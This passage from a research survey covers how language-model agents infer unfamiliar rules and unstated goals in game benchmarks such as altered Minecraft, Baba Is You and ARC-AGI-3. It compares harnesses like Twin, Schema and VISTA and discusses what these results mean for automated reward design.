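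To see which parts mattered, Lee, Kim and colleagues replaced XENON's procedures with prompts asking the language model to correct itself, or removed correction altogether. The table gives the share of the 67 recipes that the agent had right at the end:

| Ingredients corrected by | Actions corrected by | Ordinary rules | New ingredients | New actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XENON | XENON | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
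| XENON | Language model | 93% | 93% | 12% | 12% |
| Language model | XENON | 57% | 30% | 57% | 29% |
| Nothing | XENON | 53% | 13% | 53% | 13% |
| Nothing | Nothing | 46% | 13% | 19% | 11% |

The language model's self-correction did not help when the actions changed. Lee, Kim and colleagues consider it ineffective for ingredients too, but there it raised accuracy from 13% to 30%, a modest but real improvement. A stronger model would probably do better.

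XENON's first response to failure relies on names, so it could easily go wrong in a world with arbitrary recipes. Its last resort, gathering a lot of everything, doesn't depend on names and probably explains much of its success. This works only if the agent can gather that much. In a visual version of Minecraft with ordinary rules and a clumsier agent, XENON learned only about 60% of the recipes.

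Experience can therefore correct a wrong list of ingredients as well as a wrong amount, at least when the agent executes its plans perfectly. But XENON doesn't write rewards, and no agent in the altered-recipe test has to learn a skill from rewards. A direct test of reward design would combine SCALAR's model-written rewards with the altered ingredients used by Lee, Kim and colleagues.

### Rules in prose and rules as code

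In Mars, an agent has to discover the rules before it can use them. *Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) removes that step by using Baba Is You, a puzzle game that displays its rules as blocks of words inside each level. When three blocks line up to read WALL IS STOP, walls block the way. The player can push the blocks to make new rules, such as WALL IS YOU, which puts the player in control of the walls. Applying such a rule is similar to naming the winner under an inverse rule on a game board.

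Xu and colleagues use the term semantic inertia for a model's tendency to follow what it learned in training when the current rules contradict it. They measured it in 45 situations where the rules and habit favour different moves. A model's score is the probability it gives the rule-following move minus the probability it gives the habitual one. If it gives them 0.30 and 0.48, for example, it scores −0.18. The researchers explained the rules in ordinary sentences in one prompt and as code in another.

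| Model | Parameters | Rules in prose | Rules as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 0.155 | 0.018 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.030 | 0.091 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | −0.112 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 0.484 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.172 | 0.160 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.089 | 0.252 |
| Llama-3 | 1 billion | −0.098 | 0.091 |
| Llama-3 | 8 billion | −0.157 | 0.223 |
| Llama-3 | 70 billion | −0.183 | 0.290 |

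Within each family, larger models scored worse than smaller ones when the rules were written in prose, but better when the rules were written as code. Xu and colleagues conclude that prose triggers habits that are stronger in larger models, and that code suppresses these habits.

The scores don't directly measure reasoning ability, though. The smallest Qwen model, given the rules in prose, has the highest score in the table, but it probably doesn't understand the puzzles better than Llama-3-70B. A small model may have such weak expectations about walls that it repeats whatever the prompt emphasises. The pattern within each family is more informative than comparisons between families.

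#### Training on contradictory pairs

Xu and colleagues also trained a model to resist these habits. They gave Qwen2.5-7B about 600 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair show the same map, but one might contain the rule WALL IS STOP and the other WALL IS PASS. For each, the model has to write a Python program that computes the result of any move. If *v* is the map, *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the two sets of rules and *c*⁺ and *c*⁻ the matching programs, training minimises

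−log *P*(*c*⁺ | *v*, *r*⁺) − 2 log *P*(*c*⁻ | *v*, *r*⁻).

The factor of 2 makes errors on the unusual rules count double.

A simplified case shows why the pairs help. Suppose the model chooses between two programs, one in which walls stop the player and one in which they don't. If walls stopped the player in 95% of its training examples, the model could ignore the rules, always give the first program a probability of 0.95, and have an average loss of only about 0.2. With contradictory pairs, a model that ignores the rules does best by giving that program a probability of one third, which results in a loss of −ln(1/3) − 2 ln(2/3) ≈ 1.9 per pair. A model that reads the rules can bring the loss close to zero.

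In the full system, the trained model writes the program and an ordinary search algorithm uses it to find a solution. Xu and colleagues compared success rates on three sets of puzzles:

| System | Rules match habit | Rules contradict habit | Rules must change during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, choosing moves directly | 62.2% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing code to solve the puzzle | 71.1% | 31.1% | 28.0% |
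| Qwen2.5-72B, writing code to solve the puzzle | 62.2% | 53.3% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary training, plus search | 88.9% | 60.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with contradictory pairs, plus search | 93.3% | 75.6% | 62.0% |
| People who had watched a tutorial | 95.6% | 82.2% | 78.0% |

The two trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B offer the fairest comparison. With paired examples, the model solved 2 more of 45 puzzles when the rules matched its habits and 7 more of 45 when they contradicted them, which is what we would expect if pairing mainly weakens habits. The comparison with Gemini is less fair because the trained model had trained on puzzles from the same benchmark and used a search algorithm. The published version of *Code over Words* adds a controlled comparison, from which Xu and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from executable code, not just from formatting the rules like code.

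A reward designer might therefore handle unfamiliar rules better if its prompt included them as working code. This is an extrapolation, since the models in this study chose moves or wrote simulators but did not write reward functions.

The −0.18 and +0.29 scores also can't show how a current reasoning model would behave. They come from next-word probabilities in older open models, whereas a reasoning model can write thousands of words before choosing a move and may notice the conflict as it does so. The puzzle test comes closer because it included Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning switched on. All three solved only 13.3% of the puzzles with contradictory rules when they chose moves directly. But DeepSeek reached its 16,000-token limit on those puzzles, so it may not have had room to finish reasoning, and newer models have replaced all three.

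## Games that never state their goal

In Mars and the altered versions of Minecraft, agents had to discover the rules but knew the goal. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, gives them neither the rules nor the goal. Models play these games but don't write rewards for them, so the results concern goal inference, which is only one part of reward design.

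### Coloured grids without instructions

Each game shows a grid of 64×64 squares in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square, and has to find out what these actions do. A game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that an agent moving at random sometimes completes it, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists the expectations that the games may draw on: objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical or enclose one another, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The designers ban letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They publish each game under a four-character code because its working title might reveal the goal.

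*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes one of the games, FT09. Small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Clicking a tile changes its colour. A new player doesn't know any of these rules, or even that the patterns have meaning.

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time. The human baseline for a level is the median among the people who completed it. If the baseline is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the level scores (*h* ÷ *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15. An agent that takes 40 actions where people took 20 scores 0.25, and an unfinished level scores 0. Later levels count for more, and a perfect total is 100%. An agent can reason or run simulations for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score.

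### Scores, with and without a memory

Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its memory, tools and working procedure. ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. The standard one, which is closest to a model playing directly, carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The other, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that the model's maker designed for it.

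ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the semi-private games, which the foundation does not publish. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Models had scored below 1% on the benchmark when it launched six months earlier. The newest figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, who reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December but does not specify which set of games they cover:

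| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter contains no information about the games, so these gaps are mostly due to memory. Even at its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, compared with 35.2% in the standard harness. A low score in the standard harness is therefore weak evidence that a model is bad at inferring goals. The model may have inferred them well and then failed to retain what it had learned.

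Researchers outside the foundation usually test their own harnesses on the 25 public games, which have 183 levels in total. Results on that set are:

| Model | Official harness | General coding harness | Best purpose-built harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 57.4–62.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40.7% | | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 58.7% | 99.2% |

Scores on the public games probably overstate how well a harness works, because its developers can study those games while they build it. Lehmann and Vahdati measured a related effect by having models write their own harnesses and revise them twice after seeing results on five of the public games. Across 27 attempts, the average score rose by 8.4 points on those five games but by only 2.8 points on the other twenty, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Memorisation is less of a concern for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose training data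 ends in February 2026, a month before the games came out, but newer models may have been trained on them.

### Twin's test for a goal

In Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Twin*, a harness makes the model state its guess about the goal as code and then test it. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes a program with two functions. One predicts the next grid from the current grid and an action, and the other decides whether a grid is a goal. The system works as follows:

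1. The program starts out predicting that nothing ever changes, and its goal test rejects every grid.
2. After each real move, the harness records the grid before, the action and the grid after.
3. The harness replays the whole record in the program. If the program gets a single square wrong, the agent may not move again until the model has corrected the code.
4. Once the program reproduces everything so far, the harness searches it for a route to the goal. If it finds none, it makes a wider search for reachable states that look like progress, for example because a colour has disappeared or a compact region has changed.
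5. The model writes a goal test that describes what is distinctive about the most promising of these states.
6. The harness applies this test to every recorded grid. If the test accepts any of them, the harness discards it.
7. The harness finds the shortest route to a state that passes the test, and the agent follows it one move at a time, stopping if the real grid differs from the prediction.

Step 6 works because completing a level immediately replaces the winning grid with the next level, so no grid in the record is a goal. Suppose the model guesses that a level ends when a yellow tile touches the wall. If a yellow tile touched the wall on the fourth move and the level continued, the agent can reject the guess without making another move.

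Step 7 can end in three ways. If the level ends, the goal is confirmed. If the agent reaches exactly the state it was aiming for and nothing happens, the harness permanently excludes that state and moves on to the next candidate. If a prediction fails on the way, the agent has learned that its program is wrong but has not yet tested the goal, so the model repairs the program and the agent tries again. A failure caused by a wrong belief about the rules therefore can't be mistaken for evidence against the goal. Reward designers often can't make that distinction, because a failed training run could result from a wrong goal, a wrong belief about the rules, or a coding error.

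#### Many tests of the rules, few of the goal

The program has to predict the grid after each move, so every move tests the rules, but only a completed level shows what winning looks like. In Twin's 25 runs, only 179 of the agent's roughly 11,000 moves completed a level.

A wrong prediction is also more informative than a wrong guess about the goal. The model can see exactly which squares the program got wrong, which helps it find the faulty line of code. Reaching a state that turns out not to be the goal rules out that state, but doesn't indicate which of the others to try.

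An agent can complete a level and still be unsure of the goal. If the level ends when the last of three tiles turns blue, the goal could be that all the tiles are blue, that they all match, or that no red is left. The agent may need another level to find out which.

#### What Twin achieved

Twin completed 179 of the 183 public levels, including every level in 23 games, and needed fewer actions than people on 158 of the levels it completed. Its first guess at the goal was right on 156 of the 179 levels, before it received any reward for completing them. On the other 23 levels, it found the goal by searching.

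The figure of 156 is impressive, but it doesn't show how often the model guessed the goal correctly with no earlier success to rely on. Levels in the same game share their basic rules, and Twin keeps its program from one level to the next. Only 25 of the 179 levels were the first in their game. On the other 154, the program could already contain a goal test that had worked.

In OpenAI's general coding harness, the same model completed 148 levels and scored 61.1%, compared with 93.3% for Twin. Switching harnesses removed the program, the replay check, the search and the goal testing together, so the comparison can't show how much the goal testing contributed. Skoutnev and colleagues also quote 7.8% for the model playing directly, but this matches its score on the semi-private games. Its official score on the public games is 13.3%.

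Twin's failures show that working out the goal was often harder than predicting moves. In the game SP80, the program predicted 92.3% of moves exactly, yet Twin got stuck on the sixth level because it couldn't work out how to complete it. In SC25, a hidden countdown meant that testing each possible order of actions took many actions, and Twin used 647 of its 701 actions on one level. The general coding harness scored 44.8% on that game by trial and error, compared with Twin's 32.7%.

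### Schema and VISTA

Other harnesses reach similar scores while requiring less testing of the goal, or without any program. In *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model also writes a program, checks it against past moves and searches it for a plan. The model chooses the target of each search, which can be the suspected goal, a useful intermediate state, or a situation that would settle a question about the rules. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games with Schema and 58.7% in a general coding harness.

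Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time and tested each version on the ten hardest games, using an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The full system scored 72.9%. When the model described the rules in prose instead of code, the score fell to 58.8%. It fell furthest, to 52.4%, when the agent no longer stopped at the first wrong prediction. In one game, the agent assumed it could refuel at the same station twice, and it followed its plan for 42 moves after the first sign of trouble, until it ran out of energy.

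The same study used DiG-bench, a set of text games that also hide their rules and the way to win. The games are made of short strings of letters, numbers and symbols. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra solved all 21 public games with Schema and 19 with a basic harness. The difference was larger at the medium setting, where it solved 19 with Schema and 11 with the basic harness.

In *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model looks at pictures of the grid, reasons in ordinary language rather than with a program, and keeps notes. The harness stores every picture, and the model can return to any of them and enlarge part of it. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games this way. Explicit goal tests are therefore one good way to play these games, but the results don't show that an agent needs them. The successful harnesses all keep a complete record of what happened, which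 the model can consult or check its ideas against.

VISTA also provides a small test of how a game's appearance affects goal inference and play when its rules stay the same. The official harness presents each grid as rows of numbers. When Han and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol pictures instead, its score rose from the official 13.3% to 47.3%. Pictures may make it easier for a model to use prior knowledge of objects and space. But in the full VISTA harness, text grids did about as well as pictures, so a model with a good memory can apparently recover the same information from numbers.

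### Listening to people play

You can't tell from a score whether a player guessed the goal or reached it by accident. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud while playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The collection, published in October, has 144 recordings from 64 people. The researchers compared these with 250 published model runs, 100 from models playing directly and 150 from models in harnesses.

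They first listed 354 mechanisms, meaning single rules such as "clicking a green support removes it". For each run, they then noted when a mechanism first took effect and when the player first showed that they understood it. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling, and 97 of the 100 judgements about understanding that the researchers checked were correct. The main comparisons are:

| | People | Models in harnesses |
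|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms recognised before they first took effect | 4.0% | 7.3–11.3% |
| Successful runs with an analogy to something outside the game | 37 of 144 | 26 of 119 |
| Wrong beliefs later corrected, in successful runs | 11 of 15 | 451 of 593 |
| Information-seeking actions with no hypothesis behind them | 40.6% | 10.7% |

Recognising a mechanism before seeing it work requires a prior. For example, one player identified a green endpoint as the goal and headed for it before knowing what it did. Such cases were uncommon for both models and people, so the players learned most mechanisms by watching them work. Priors could still have helped them understand what they saw.

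The models' higher rate of early recognition may not mean they have better priors. Models write out their assumptions in notes and code, whereas people leave a lot unsaid even when asked to talk continuously. The same difference probably explains much of the gap between the models' 593 wrong beliefs and people's 15. People and models corrected similar shares of the mistakes the researchers could identify, 73% and 76%.

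Some of the first guesses came from analogies. One model compared FT09 to Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button switches its neighbours on or off. A person took an object for a teleporting pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when it did not teleport anything. The player's guess was a semantic prior, and it did little harm because the player could test it at once.

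Liu and colleagues found that when models had not settled on a goal, they still named at least one candidate on 79 of 83 occasions, compared with 36 of 57 for people. People were also more willing to try things just to see what would happen. This could help when every obvious candidate is wrong, though Liu and colleagues did not test it.

The correction rates can't show how often a wrong belief keeps a player from winning, because the collection includes only successful runs by people. It would leave out someone who mistook a decoy for the goal and gave up after an hour. The model figures for analogies and corrections also come from successful runs. They show that players who eventually won had usually recovered from the mistakes they revealed. However, 142 of the models' wrong beliefs were never corrected, so a player can win while still believing something false.

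### Easy to misread, but not designed to mislead

ARC-AGI-3 resembles the masked-meaning version of Dubey and colleagues' platform game more than the reversed one. Its designers removed familiar pictures and names but kept objects that stand out, hold together and behave consistently. The general expectations that objects will have these properties mattered most to people in the platform game. A model with the same expectations can do well without identifying what any object represents.

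The high scores therefore show that models' priors about objects and space fit these games, and that models can often infer a goal when its appearance has no familiar meaning. They don't show that models can handle misleading appearances. An agent that scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 could still fail a reversed game, where a bright, isolated square at the end of a path might be a trap and the goal might look like part of the wall.

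Twin's search has its own prior, which favours states with visible changes. That is sensible when designers make progress visible. If the winning state looked almost the same as the starting one, while many useless actions produced dramatic colour changes, Twin would try those actions first. It would rule them out one by one, but each mistake would still use up moves, and the true goal might never come up in its search.

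Liu and colleagues similarly call for future tests to use games whose rules contradict familiar priors, and give Mars as an example. A test of misleading goals would have to combine the altered rules of Mars with the unstated goals of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize notes that its games, unlike many real tasks, have fixed rules and definite endings.

### Testing a goal before writing its reward

Twin doesn't train an agent on a reward, but a reward designer could use its procedure to test a goal before writing the reward. That could save a lot of training, since each trial in Wang and colleagues' refinement procedure took 500 episodes.

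Suppose a room contains a decoy that looks like treasure, and the designer first guesses that the agent should pick it up. The designer writes this guess as a goal test and applies it to recordings of earlier attempts. If an agent has already picked up the decoy without triggering the success signal, the designer can reject the guess before training begins. If no recording shows this, the designer has an agent pick up the decoy once and checks the signal. One such test can supply the evidence that the Bayesian calculation for the decoy required, provided that reaching the true goal would reliably trigger the signal.

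The exclusion can be too broad, though. In Dubey and colleagues' game, touching the door without the key would rule out the test "the player is touching the door", but it should not rule out the door altogether. Twin largely avoids this error by excluding exact states of the whole grid instead of single objects. This works only if the state shows everything that matters, and Skoutnev and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't handle variables that never appear on the screen.

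Even after confirming the goal, the designer would have only a sparse reward. With an accurate program of the environment, it could count the steps from each state to the goal and turn those counts into a potential for shaping. The counts would reflect walls and lava, which the straight-line distances in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments ignored. No experiment has yet combined these methods in a room with reversed appearances.

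The procedure depends on a success signal. Without one, any recorded state might have been an unnoticed success, so the designer could neither confirm nor reject a guess. A faulty signal is also dangerous because the designer would treat its mistakes as proof. In the NetHack task, the first hallucinated oracle would have confirmed the wrong goal.

Trials also have to take a manageable amount of time and computation. Twin minimizes its real moves by rehearsing them in a program, but it processed an average of about 224,000 tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each one. The rehearsals rely on a small grid and rules that always give the same result. A robot's movements vary continuously, so its program could only approximate them, and the designer would have to decide how close is close enough. A robot may also need a full training run to reach a candidate state, in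 which case testing a goal takes as much time and computation as training on the wrong reward.
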